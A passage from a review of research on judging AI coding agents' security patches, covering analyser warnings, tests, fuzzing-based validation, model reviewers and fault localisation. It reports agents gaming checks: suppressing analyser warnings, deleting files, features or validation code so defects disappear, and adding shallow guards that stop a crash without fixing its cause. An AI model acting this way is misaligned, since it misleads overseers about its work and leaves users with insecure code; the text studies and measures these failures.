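An agent can also turn the warning off. SonarQube, a widely used analyser, ignores a line of Java that ends with the comment `//NOSONAR`, and a certain annotation on a method or class makes it ignore a given rule throughout that code. Developers use these to silence false alarms. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a system in which one agent decides whether a warning is real, and a second then either fixes the code or suppresses the warning. The instructions favour the single-line comment, because an annotation on a whole class could also hide warnings about code added later. If the first agent mistakes a real fault for a false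 alarm, the fault stays in the code and the warning disappears.

Wynter found that agents sometimes used a blunter method, deleting the file that contained the defect. Each defect had been planted in a pull request that added a small feature. Without the checker, Fable deleted the file or did something equivalent in 44 of 125 runs, Sonnet in 31 and Haiku in 13. Counting every run in which the defect was gone would have raised Fable's score from 45% to 80% and put it ahead of Sonnet, which repaired slightly more defects.

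Findings from the checker didn't by themselves stop agents from removing the feature. When Wynter turned off the part of the checker that reports deleted files, Haiku removed the feature in 19 runs, Sonnet in 29 and Fable in 17. With that part on, the numbers fell to 7, 2 and 0, and most of the runs that made up the difference became real repairs. But the check covers only deleted or emptied files. In 21 of the Python runs counted as repaired, across all conditions, the agent had kept the file but deleted the validation code inside it. That satisfied a rule against importing from another layer, because the code that needed the import was gone.

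Running the project's tests would catch some of these deletions, and OmniCode's score uses tests for this purpose. Existing tests offer little protection for a new feature that has no tests yet.

### A verdict on a finished patch

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, used scanners to judge patches that had already passed other checks. They ran seven agent systems, all with the small model GPT-4o-mini, on 150 Python security tasks. Some tasks asked for a secure version of an insecure piece of code, and others for a fix to a known flaw in an open-source project. Each of the 1,030 usable results went through four levels:

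1. The code has to parse.
2. It has to pass the available functional checks, including tests.
3. Bandit, a security scanner for Python, must report no finding of high severity.
4. A score based on patterns in the code, such as user input near a dangerous operation, must stay below a threshold.

Nobody attacked the programs, so even the fourth level, which the paper calls an exploitability assessment, is a form of static analysis.

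The scanners flagged 252 patches that had passed the first two levels. The researchers read them and confirmed that 170 were unsafe. The other 82, about a third, were false alarms. In some, the risky code appeared only in a test that would never go into use, and in others a safeguard elsewhere already made it harmless. These judgements are not clear-cut. A second researcher independently classified 35 of the cases and agreed with the first on 28.

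In 82 of the 170 unsafe patches, the agent left out a protection that the task called for. In one task, a program built an operating-system command from outside input. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call unchanged. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. Another 52 patches introduced a new flaw, including ten that wrote a password or secret key directly into the code. The remaining 36 contained a defence that an attacker could get around, such as checking a file path by comparing text. Four of the seven systems used several agents, and most of those four included a reviewer, but it rarely caught the problem in the confirmed cases.

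The study shows that a patch can pass its tests and still be insecure, but not how often this happens. The researchers read only the patches that the scanners had flagged, so they would have missed any flaw that the scanners missed. They also chose the tasks partly to find more examples of patterns they had already seen. A stronger model would probably leave fewer of these flaws.

That last point affects how far to trust an alarm, because the share of alarms that are right depends on how many patches are bad to begin with. Take an invented analyser that flags 80% of bad patches and 10% of good ones, and run it on 1,000 patches:

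| | 20% of patches are bad | 5% of patches are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad patches it flags | 160 of 200 | 40 of 50 |
| Good patches it flags | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 160 of 240, or 67% | 40 of 135, or 30% |
| Share of unflagged patches that are bad | 40 of 760, or 5.3% | 10 of 865, or 1.2% |

If the analyser flags a share *s* of bad patches and a share *f* of good ones, and a share *b* of all patches are bad, the share of alarms that are right is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The analyser is the same in both columns, but most of its alarms are wrong in the column with the better agent because fewer of that agent's patches are bad. In the study by Bai and colleagues, 67% of alarms were right on security tasks with a weak model. The same scanners would probably do worse on everyday patches from a strong model.

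False alarms matter less when researchers compare large groups of patches, as long as the alarms are about equally common in each group. For example, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) analyzes 37,623 pull requests by people and agents.

The harm a false alarm does to a single patch depends on the response to it. A maintainer can dismiss the warning in a minute, but an agent told to fix problems tends to change the code. Wynter had the three models review five pull requests that contained no defect, without the checker. They changed the code in 66 of 75 runs, and Fable deleted the new feature in five of those runs.

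If a harness sends every flagged patch back for another round, it returns 40 bad patches and 95 good ones in the second column. The extra round then fixes more patches than it breaks only if the repair rate is more than about 2.4 times the damage rate. In the first column, a repair rate of half the damage rate would be enough.

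## Passing the tests and being correct

Tests run the program, so they can catch mistakes that compilers and analysers miss, such as a miscalculated discount. But each test covers only the inputs someone chose for it, so a patch can pass them all and still behave wrongly on other inputs.

A security flaw usually has many inputs that trigger it, and the bug report contains one. The program also has a far larger set of harmless inputs, and the project's tests contain a few of them. A plausible patch has passed only on the reported input and the tested ones, so it can still be wrong in several ways:

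| Fault | A change to the shop program with this fault | An input that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks only the reported input, or one route to the flaw | Add `&& i < 10` to the loop in `total` | A full wish list of five items, if another page also calls `total`: the loop reads a sixth slot |
| It changes the result for valid input | Refuse baskets of more than nine items | Any basket of ten |
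| It deletes the feature | Remove the total from the receipt page, where the crash occurred | Any receipt |

All three changes stop the reported crash and pass the test with two items. Deleting a feature is an extreme case of changing results for valid input, but it needs its own row because it reliably stops the crash and requires no understanding of the bug.

### Two patches for PHP's `range()`

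Le and colleagues give a real example from PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Its `range()` function returns a list of values between two endpoints, which can be numbers or text. PHP represents each type internally by a number, and the old code treated the endpoints as text if their type numbers added up to twice the number for text. The type numbers for a decimal number and an array also add up to that total, so `range(9.9, [])` ran the code for text, which crashed when it tried to read 9.9 as a string.

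PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct check of each type. In simplified form:

```diff
-    if (start_type + end_type < 2 * IS_STRING)
+    if (start_type < IS_STRING || end_type < IS_STRING)
         goto handle_numeric_inputs;
```

A more defensive patch could leave the sum alone and, just before the program reads the text, throw an error if either endpoint is not text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP lets callers mix numbers with numeric text, so `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9 to 0.9. It does so with the developers' patch but throws an error with the defensive one. The developers added a test for this call along with their fix, and it is the only check on which the two patches differ.

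Le and colleagues ran three generations of Claude models on their 112 bugs, once each, in the same harness:

| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Developer's tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

The existing tests hardly distinguish the models, or good patches from bad ones. Opus 4.7 stopped 101 of the 112 crashes, but 33 of those 101 patches failed the developer's tests. In Le and colleagues' figures, the rate of passing the developer's tests rose 16.9 points and the rate of stopping crashes rose 12.5, although they write that the first improves much more slowly. The gap between the two rates has narrowed only slightly, from 33.9 points to 29.5.

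The gap also depends on what the agent is given. For the 62 Go bugs, the proof of concept is a short program that calls the faulty function. Sonnet 4.0 stopped 43 crashes without that program and 59 with it, but the number of bugs on which it passed the developer's tests rose only from 26 to 30. Most of the extra patches therefore stopped the crash without doing what the developers intended.

### How PatchBench checks a patch

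Developers don't write tests for all code, and the tests they do write cover few inputs. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues generated inputs by *fuzzing*, or running a program on large numbers of automatically altered inputs. The benchmark has 213 flaws from 32 C and C++ projects. The researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the code and altered the surrounding lines so that a memorised fix would not fit. They also chose flaws whose fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report.

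The validation goes through these steps:

1. A directed fuzzer starts from the proof of concept, follows the same path through the program, and then branches off. In ten minutes it finds a median of 33 further inputs that trigger the flaw.
2. An ordinary fuzzer explores the program more widely for another ten minutes and adds a median of four.
3. The system runs every input on the vulnerable program and on the program with the reference patch. Both have a *sanitizer*, a built-in checker such as AddressSanitizer. Inputs that trigger the flaw only in the vulnerable program form the crashing set, and inputs that cause no error in either form the harmless set.
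4. The agent's version has to run the whole crashing set without a sanitizer error. It may process these inputs or reject them.
5. It also has to run the harmless set without a sanitizer error, which catches patches that introduce a new memory fault.
6. Its output on the harmless set has to match the output with the reference patch. Depending on the program, the output may be decoded values, files or the results of function calls. The reference version first runs three times, and the system drops any input whose output varies.
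7. It has to pass every unit test, a small test of one part of the program, that the reference version passes.

A task counts as solved only if the patch passes steps 4 to 7.

In the shop program, step 6 could catch the edit `i <= count && i < 10`, which charges customers for an item they have removed, but only if some fuzzed input removed an item from a basket. The method is much more thorough than a single crash test, though it still depends on which inputs the fuzzers produce.

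### What the extra checks caught

Shen and colleagues tested eight pairings of a general-purpose harness with a model, and three specialised systems from the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held this contest from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. Atlantis won it and RoboDuck came third. These are seven of the eleven agents, with the average over all eleven:

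| Agent | Original crash stopped | Whole crashing set safe | Harmless behaviour kept | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
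| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |
| Average of all eleven | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

A patch that fails to fix a bug can still leave a program's behaviour on harmless inputs intact, because it changes little. This is probably why RoboDuck does better on harmless inputs than on the original crash.

On average, agents' success rates are 1.83 times as high on the crash test alone as under full validation. The two measures also rank agents differently. GPT-5 in OpenHands ranks fourth by crashes stopped but eighth by tasks solved, just behind Gemini 3.5 Flash. It leads Gemini by 18 points on the crash test, but under full validation it solves about four fewer tasks. That four-task gap is small enough that another run might reverse it.

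Codex's patches stopped the original crash in 207 tasks, but 81 of those patches failed a later check. In 41 of the 81, Codex had added a guard near the reported crash but left other ways to trigger the flaw. In the chemistry library RDKit, for example, it enlarged one array just before the overflow, but the same bad values could still overflow other arrays. The examples of the other faults in the first table come from other agents. In assimp, a library for 3D models, Claude Code rewrote a loop, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces in the model. In nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, the AI Cyber Challenge system Buttercup stopped an overflow by deleting the whole block that extracts details of encrypted connections.

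To measure the value of comparing outputs, the researchers removed that check and kept the others. The average share of tasks counted as solved rose by 8.1 points, and every agent's share rose by at least 4.7. Codex had 18 patches that failed only the output comparison. The researchers read all 18 and found that none fixed the flaw.

The full validation also accepts some bad patches. Manual review found that 7.1% of the passing Codex patches and 6.8% of the passing Atlantis patches left part of the cause in place. These patches changed the program's state in ways that none of the generated inputs exercised. For Codex, that is about nine of 126 patches, and counting them as failures would lower its score from 59.2% to about 55%.

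### Patches that experts rejected

Other researchers found similar gaps when they read patches by hand. *AutoPatchBench*, which Meta released in April 2025, has 136 C and C++ flaws found by fuzzing. After a patch builds and stops the crash, the benchmark fuzzes the program for ten more minutes. It then uses *differential testing*, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for differences. It pauses the agent's version and the reference version at matching points and compares the arguments, local variables and return values of their functions.

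In a trial on 113 of the simpler flaws, every model produced a patch that built and stopped the crash for about 60% of them, but only 5% to 11% also passed the fuzzing and the comparison. The patch generator could edit only functions named in the crash report, and the models dated from early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The trial is more useful as a test of the checks. Security experts read 44 patches from Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the fuzzing and judged 39 of them wrong. The comparison rejected 32 of those 39 but accepted the other seven, along with all five good patches, so seven of the twelve patches it accepted were wrong.

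Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the AI Cyber Challenge after it ended. Its final contained 63 planted flaws in C and Java projects. They gave each flaw, with its crashing input, to Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to MultiRetrieval, a small patching agent from Atlantis. Automatic validation checked whether the patched project built, stopped crashing on that input and passed its tests. Two experts then checked whether the patches were correct. Claude Code produced passing patches for 53 flaws, of which 20 were wrong. MultiRetrieval produced passing patches for 57, of which 26 were wrong. Of the patches that the more accurate finalists submitted during the contest, 16% to 21% were wrong.

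These rates affect how to read studies that rely only on automatic checks. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, report that Claude Code repaired 16 of 19 Java flaws from the same contest. They count a repair as correct if it stops the given crash and passes the project's tests, so the 16 are plausible patches, some of which are probably wrong.

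Newer models do better, but the problem remains. For Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), the group behind Atlantis ran ten combinations of harness and model on the same 63 flaws in February 2026, once each, and read all 630 results by hand. The best combinations fixed about 45 flaws correctly, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier study. But between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were still wrong, depending on the combination. The reviewers sorted the 145 wrong patches by fault, sometimes listing a patch under more than one:

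| Fault | Entries |
|---|---|
| Changes or breaks normal behaviour | 55 |
| Fixes the symptom and leaves the cause | 38 |
| Adds a guard that is too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Relies on the wrong function or type, such as a packet length that the attacker controls | 15 |
| Uses the wrong kind of defence | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed about whether it was wrong | 4 |

### When a good patch differs from the reference

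A bug often has more than one acceptable fix. A check that accepts only the maintainers' version will reject other correct fixes and make agents look worse than they are. How often this happens depends on what the check compares.

The developer's tests are the most likely to reject a correct patch, because they can require a name or an error message that the bug report never mentions. They can also fail for reasons unrelated to the fix. Le and colleagues describe an agent that correctly fixed a bug in Fiber, a web framework for Go, but also updated a test in the same file as the maintainers' test. The harness then could not apply the maintainers' changes to that file, so it scored the fix as a failure. This problem affected as many as 32% of cases in one full run. The harness now restores the test files before it applies the developer's tests. Le and colleagues recommend treating the pass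 rate on the developer's tests as a lower bound on the quality of the patches and reporting it next to the crash rate.

Comparing a program's internal values, as AutoPatchBench does, can also reject good patches, because two programs can reach the same results by different routes. The comparison rejected none of the five good patches in Meta's sample, but five are too few to show that such errors are rare. A check that wrongly rejected a third of good patches would still accept all five about 13% of the time.

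PatchBench compares only the program's output, so an agent is free to write the code differently. The researchers reviewed the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that all were wrong. This is good evidence that the comparison rarely rejects correct patches, though a check with a false rejection rate of up to about 15% could plausibly give the same result. They did this review for only one agent.

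Much of the drop in PatchBench scores is unrelated to matching the reference's output. On average, 83.1% of patches stop the original crash and 65.9% make the program safe on the whole set of crashing inputs, so 17 of the 38 points between the crash rate and the solve rate come from programs that still fail on a related input. These programs are unsafe whichever fix their maintainers prefer. Experts also seem to disagree rarely, on four of the 145 patches that Team Atlanta reviewed. The objection is therefore reasonable for individual patches, especially under developers' tests, but it can't explain most of the gap between plausible and correct patches.

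### Checking without a reference

Outside a benchmark, an agent normally works on a bug that nobody has fixed, so it has no reference patch or developer-written tests. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program's output with the unpatched program's. They point out that this comparison can't account for behaviour that a correct patch changes on purpose.

Suppose a customer in the shop program has removed the third of three items, and its old price is still in slot 2. The original loop wrongly adds that price, and so does the plausible edit `i <= count && i < 10`. The correct edit, `i < count`, leaves it out. A check that compares patches with the unpatched program would therefore accept the wrong patch and flag the correct one.

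The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge also had to check their patches without a reference. All seven systems built the patched program and replayed the crash, and six also ran the project's tests. According to Zhang and colleagues, the more accurate systems tended to add checks such as replaying several crashing inputs, fuzzing the patched program for a few minutes, or asking a model to review the patch. Shellphish's system fuzzed each patch for five minutes, and every patch it submitted was correct. Zhang and colleagues warn that this accuracy probably also reflects strict filtering and which flaws the system happened to patch.

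### Tests that the agent writes

An agent can also write its own tests. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google engineers like patches to include tests. A fail-to-pass test shows the reviewer that the agent has reproduced some fault and that the patch removes it. On 120 bugs from Google's code, agents that wrote a fix and a test together produced plausible fixes for at least as many bugs as agents that wrote only the fix.

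The same model writes the fix and the test, so a misunderstanding of the bug can end up in both. Cheng and colleagues list fixes overfitted to the agent's own test among the main reasons for failure. Their system can run the test on the old code to confirm that it fails, and have a model judge whether it fails because of the reported bug. These steps show that the test detects something, but they can't show that it checks for the right behaviour.

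*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) presents BOBA-Bench, which measures what happens when agents rely on such tests. The benchmark contains 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The requests include new features as well as fixes. An agent receives each request in a new conversation and works on the code left by its work on earlier requests. Hidden tests grade every step, but the agent never learns the result.

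Ten agents completed about 95% of individual requests but, on average, 51% of chains of 20 requests. If each request had an independent 5% chance of failing, 36% of chains (0.95²⁰) would have no failures. The agents had no failures in 39% of chains, and some of the other chains recovered by the end. The agents usually submitted work after their own tests had passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

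In a separate experiment, four models wrote tests from the request alone. The human developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of these test suites, depending on the model. Some of the failures probably came from tests that assumed details the request had left open, but a suite that fails correct code is still a poor basis for judging a patch.

### Models as reviewers

Cuadron and Gupta also had the ten models review finished work. Each model saw 1,090 wrong implementations, each paired with a correct one of the same request by the same model. The reviewers could write and run tests, and did not know who had written the code. On average they were right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These are some of the individual results:

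| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten models. GPT-6 Astra accepted only about 40% of the wrong code, but it also accepted only about 42% of the correct code, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'.

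This was a hard test because an agent had already submitted the wrong implementations as finished, so the obvious mistakes were mostly gone. A model had also written the requests based on the hidden tests. Although three models checked each request against its tests, some of the "wrong" code may have followed a reasonable interpretation of an unclear request. Reviewers would probably do better on a random sample of agents' mistakes.

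Models may be more useful when they compare several patches for the same bug. Team Atlanta gave a model patches that had passed the automatic checks, written by three or more agents, and asked it to choose one. On the bugs where at least one patch was wrong, its choices were correct at least as often as the best single agent's patches, and usually more often. Three candidates worked about as well as ten. A patch that hides a crash may be easier to recognise next to one that removes the cause.

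### One message from outside

BOBA-Bench also tested how much an agent gains from an outside check. After each failed request, the agent received a message saying only that verification had failed, and had one attempt at a repair. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models, and for three of them it was small enough to be due to chance. Starting again on the same code without the message did not help, so the improvement came from learning that something was wrong. However, the repairs also raised the share of chains in which an agent broke a previously passing test by 3 to 9 points.

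The hidden tests that triggered the message catch far more errors than most users would notice, so the gain in ordinary use would probably be smaller. False alarms rarely broke working code. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected correct work by two of the models, the code still passed after about 98% of the needless repair rounds. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of the messages.

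## Finding the code that needs to change

An agent can write a careful fix in the wrong place, and researchers disagree about how many failures happen this way. If most do, developers should work on improving agents' search, but otherwise an agent with better search will only find the right code sooner and still be unable to repair it.

### Scoring a location

Researchers usually judge localisation by comparing the places that the agent's patch changes with the places that the reference patch changes. Suppose the shop's maintainers fix a bug by editing the function `total` in the file `cart.c` and the function `print_receipt` in `receipt.c`. Four patches by agents would score like this:

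| Functions the agent edits | At least one right file | Exactly the right files | Exactly the right functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total` and `print_receipt` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `total` and `print_header`, which is also in `receipt.c` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `total` only | Yes | No | No |
| `apply_discount` in `discount.c` | No | No | No |

Some studies check whether an agent found the right lines. In LLVM-Bench, Tian and colleagues counted a location as fully right only if the patch changed the same lines as the reference. Standards like this are harder to meet when the fix is larger. In *SoK: From Crash to Patch*, Luyao Bai, Gengda She and colleagues (2026) examined 6,946 fixed bugs in the Linux kernel and found that the median fix changes one file and five lines. The average reference patch in LLVM-Bench changes more than three files and about 130 lines, and an agent has almost no chance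 of choosing exactly those lines.

Tools that list suspected code locations instead of producing a patch need a different measure. The usual one is *Top-1 accuracy*, the share of bugs for which the first location listed is correct.

All of these measures treat the reference patch as the only correct answer. Suppose a page in the shop program passes a discount as the whole number 10, but the pricing function expects the fraction 0.1. If no other page calls that function, a programmer can fix the bug by converting the number in either place. If the maintainers changed the page, an agent that changed the function is scored as a miss at every level.

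Changing the right line is also weak evidence that a patch is correct. The incorrect edit `i <= count && i < 10` changes the same line as the correct fix for the basket bug, so it gets a full score for location.

### A crash in one place and a fault in another

The hardest bugs to locate are those where the program fails far from the mistake. Shen and colleagues describe one in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. mruby's compiler turns Ruby code into simple instructions, and its *virtual machine*, a program that imitates a processor, then carries them out.

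The compiler and the virtual machine have to agree on how to pass arguments to a function. If a call has up to 14 arguments, the compiler gives each one its own slot. If it has 15 or more, the compiler packs them all into an array in a single slot. The virtual machine counts the arguments and applies the same rule to decide whether to expect an array.

One kind of assignment breaks this agreement. It can include a keyword argument, which the caller passes by name. The keyword argument and the assigned value take up two places, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments. One line sets that limit correctly, but a later line compares the number of arguments with 14, so the compiler leaves exactly 13 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then counts 15, treats the first one as the address of an array, and reads memory that it shouldn't. The memory checker reports a crash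 in the virtual machine. The compiler doesn't appear in the report because it had already finished.

mruby's developers corrected the comparison in the compiler. An agent added a check to the virtual machine instead, so that it confirms that the value is an array before reading it. That stops the reported crash, but other routines in the virtual machine read arguments in the same way, and a similar assignment to part of an array still reads out of bounds. The new check can also pass by accident. If the first argument happens to be an array, the virtual machine unpacks it as though it held the whole list of arguments, and the program carries on with the wrong values and no error message.

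### Agents that edit where the program crashed

A crash report includes the *crash stack*, the chain of function calls that were active when the program stopped. Shen and colleagues measured how often agents patch functions on it, using SEC-bench, an older set of 300 flaws in C and C++ programs. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on the crash stack in 81% of its patches.

Editing a function on the crash stack is often right, since the developers also did so in 208 of the 300 tasks. In the other 92, 64% of Codex's patches still edited the stack and stopped the crash. Combined with the overall rate, this implies a rate of about 88% for the 208 tasks. The location of the fault therefore affects where Codex edits, but not by much.

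PatchBench contains only flaws of the second kind. For each candidate, Shen and colleagues recorded the functions that were active when the program first reached the code that the developers later patched, and the functions that were active when it crashed. They kept a flaw only if the patched functions were missing from the crash stack and the two lists had little in common:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{functions on both lists}}{\text{functions on at least one list}} \le \frac{1}{2}$$

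For example, the shop program might reach the faulty code through `main`, `checkout` and `load_basket`, and later crash in `main`, `checkout` and `total`. Two functions are on both lists and four are on at least one, so ρ is 0.5, just low enough for the flaw to stay in.

They then read the patches that had stopped the original crash but failed a later check. The most common fault was an incomplete guard near the crash, as in the mruby patch:

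| Agent | Failed patches that had stopped the crash | With an incomplete guard near the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 81 | 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 87 | 47 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 39 |

In a second pattern, the agent also edits code that runs after the fault. The patched program no longer crashes on any of the crashing inputs, but its output is wrong. Of the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison, 15 followed this pattern. So did Claude Code's assimp patch, which changed the number of faces in a 3D model. The original loop sometimes skipped a face without advancing its counter, and Claude Code gave the loop a new counter instead of fixing the skip.

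These counts show where the agents edited, but not why. The agent may have failed to find the cause, or it may have found it and still chosen the guard, which is less work and satisfies an instruction to stop the crash. A shortage of money does not explain the choice. When Shen and colleagues raised the limit from $5 to $25 per task, Codex's share of solved tasks rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

### Agents built to look for the cause

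Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, followed an agent's search as well as its final edit. They ran PatchAgent, the system from the WASM3 example, ten times on each bug in their set and found 24 bugs that it never repaired. They took the developers' patch as the right place and sorted the failures:

| What PatchAgent did | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Never found or examined the right place | 9 |
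| Examined the right line, then edited somewhere else | 9 |
| Stayed on the right line, but its patches didn't compile or didn't stop the crash | 6 |

A measure based only on the final patch would count all 18 bugs in the first two rows as misses. In half of them, the agent had already read the right code. Wang and colleagues blame the other material that had built up in the model's context, such as long chains of calls and unrelated files.

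Their own agent, Kumushi, tries to solve both problems before the model writes anything:

1. A fuzzer alters the crashing input for 12 hours and keeps every variant that still crashes the program.
2. Kumushi replays the variants and records each function that runs on the way to the crash. It adds the functions on the crash stack and others that static analysis connects to them.
3. It scores the candidates by the evidence against them, which lowers the rank of functions that appear in only a few of the crashes, and passes the top 20 to the model.
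4. The model explores the code from there and writes patches until one passes the automatic checks.

The first two steps are based on the idea that different crashing inputs tend to reach the same fault by different routes, so the functions those routes share are good places to look for it.

On 178 flaws in C and C++ programs, Kumushi produced a plausible patch for 85% and PatchAgent for 72%. Codex did about as well as Kumushi on the proof of concept, the project's tests and a set of fuzzed inputs. But when experts compared the two agents' patches without knowing which agent wrote each one, they preferred Kumushi's more often. Of the 144 bugs for which both agents had a plausible patch, the experts preferred Kumushi's for 68 and Codex's for 39, and rated the two equal for the other 37. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

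This comparison is the best evidence that directing an agent to the cause improves its patches, but the two systems differ in more than their search. The method also takes a lot of preparation, with 12 hours of fuzzing per bug, and needs an input that reproduces the crash. Luyao Bai and colleagues found that 26.7% of the kernel bugs in their set had no such input.

*Towards Better Linux Kernel Fault Localization* (2026) presents CoHiker, which applies a related method to the Linux kernel. It alters a test until it has similar versions, some that crash and some that don't. Its model compares how the kernel behaves in each case, then narrows its search from files to functions. Compared with earlier tools that use language models, CoHiker's Top-1 accuracy in finding the code was up to 26% higher for files and up to 57% higher for functions. These are relative gains, and they don't measure how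 many more bugs an agent would fix.

### Repair when the location is known

In LLVM-Bench, 97% of the incorrect patches that compiled changed different files or lines from the reference patch. That mismatch may have little to do with why they failed, because LLVM's reference patches are long and many correct patches probably change different lines too. The figure covers only incorrect patches, so it doesn't show that location is the main problem.

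Giving a model the location and measuring how many tasks it solves is more informative. Tian and colleagues did this in the part of their study without agents. Some models received code that a text search had picked out, and others received code from the files that the reference patch changes. The right files raised the average share of solved tasks from 1.04% to 2.78%, but even the best model with the right files solved only 4.02%. The agents, which had to find the files themselves, averaged 6.21%.

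Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PATCHEVAL*, made the comparison with agents, on 230 security flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python projects. In one setting, the agent received the functions that needed repair. In the other, it received the project and a description of the flaw and had to find them. A repair counted if it stopped the proof of concept and passed the unit tests. All three agents used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. Two of them also ran with feedback, in which a failed patch came back to the model with the result of the benchmark's own checks:

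| Agent | Location given | Location not given | Location given, with feedback | Location not given, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 53 | 32 | 105 | 87 |
| OpenHands | 49 | 43 | 129 | 82 |
| Claude Code | 43 | 29 | – | – |

Every agent repaired more flaws when it was told where they were, with gains of 6 to 47 repairs. Claude Code also used fewer tokens, 0.33 million per flaw instead of about 2.5 million.

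The share of flaws an agent repairs when it has to search for them is *L* × *R*, where *R* is the share it repairs when given the location and *L* is the share of those that it still repairs when it has to search. For SWE-agent without feedback, *R* is 53 of 230, or 23%, and *L* is 32 of 53, or 60%. Perfect search would have multiplied its repairs by 1/*L*, about 1.7, while perfect repair with the same search would have multiplied them by 1/*R*, about 4.3.

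*L* is between 60% and 88% in all five comparisons in the table. The figures are rough, because each setting was run only once and the ranking of the agents changes when they get feedback. But *R* is at most 23% in the three comparisons without feedback, so writing the fix was the larger problem for agents of 2025.

Wei and colleagues also tested hints within a function. Three models received the function and, in some runs, the number of a line to look at:

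| Hint | Average repairs out of 230 |
|---|---|
| No line | 46.3 |
| The exact lines of the official patch | 54.3 |
| A line within five lines of the right place | 47.0 |
| A line more than five lines away | 42.7 |

Hints that gave the exact lines to change led to eight more repairs, while hints that gave only a nearby line led to almost no additional repairs. A wrong hint may do some harm, but a difference of fewer than four repairs could be due to chance. A tool that identifies suspect lines probably has to be very accurate to be worth using.

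### Eighty kernel crashes

The strongest argument against localisation as the bottleneck comes from Luyao Bai and colleagues. They took 80 crashes that syzbot, Google's automatic tester for the Linux kernel, had reported, and had 13 configurations of models and agents write patches. Two models compared each patch with the developers' fix and decided whether it dealt with the same cause. Where the two disagreed, two of the researchers decided. These are seven of the configurations:

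| Configuration | At least one right file | Exact files | Exact functions | Fixed | Partly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no agent | 65% | 48% | 15% | 2 | 21 |
| CrashFixer, an agent for kernel bugs | 61% | 45% | 14% | 5 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 agent | 62% | 45% | 15% | 3 | 19 |
| Codex 5.6 agent | 64% | 46% | 16% | 4 | 17 |
| RGym ExplorationAgent | 56% | 44% | 14% | 4 | 16 |
| Right files given | 100% | 95% | 21% | 0 | 10 |
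| Right files and functions given | 95% | 80% | 64% | 2 | 4 |

The 11 configurations that had to find the faulty code themselves edited at least one of the right files for 55% to 66% of the kernel crashes. The best of them fixed 5 of the 80 crashes (6%). Of the two configurations that were told the location, one fixed none and the other fixed two. Luyao Bai and colleagues conclude that the difficulty in kernel repair is writing a correct fix, not finding where it belongs.

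The 6% is a harsh estimate. The study chose bugs whose first official fix had needed revision, so human experts had also got them wrong at first. The agents could not build the kernel and rerun the crash, which may have prevented several repairs. With only 80 crashes, the true rate for the best configuration could plausibly lie between 3% and 14%. The judging seems sound, since its verdicts matched an actual rerun for 32 of the 36 patches that could be built.

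Whether finding the code is far easier than fixing it depends on the measure. It is far easier if finding at least one right file is enough. But the configurations that searched for the code matched the exact functions for only 14.1% of the crashes on average, and eight of the 11 at least partly repaired a larger share. Measured by exact functions, finding all the code looks about as hard as repairing it.

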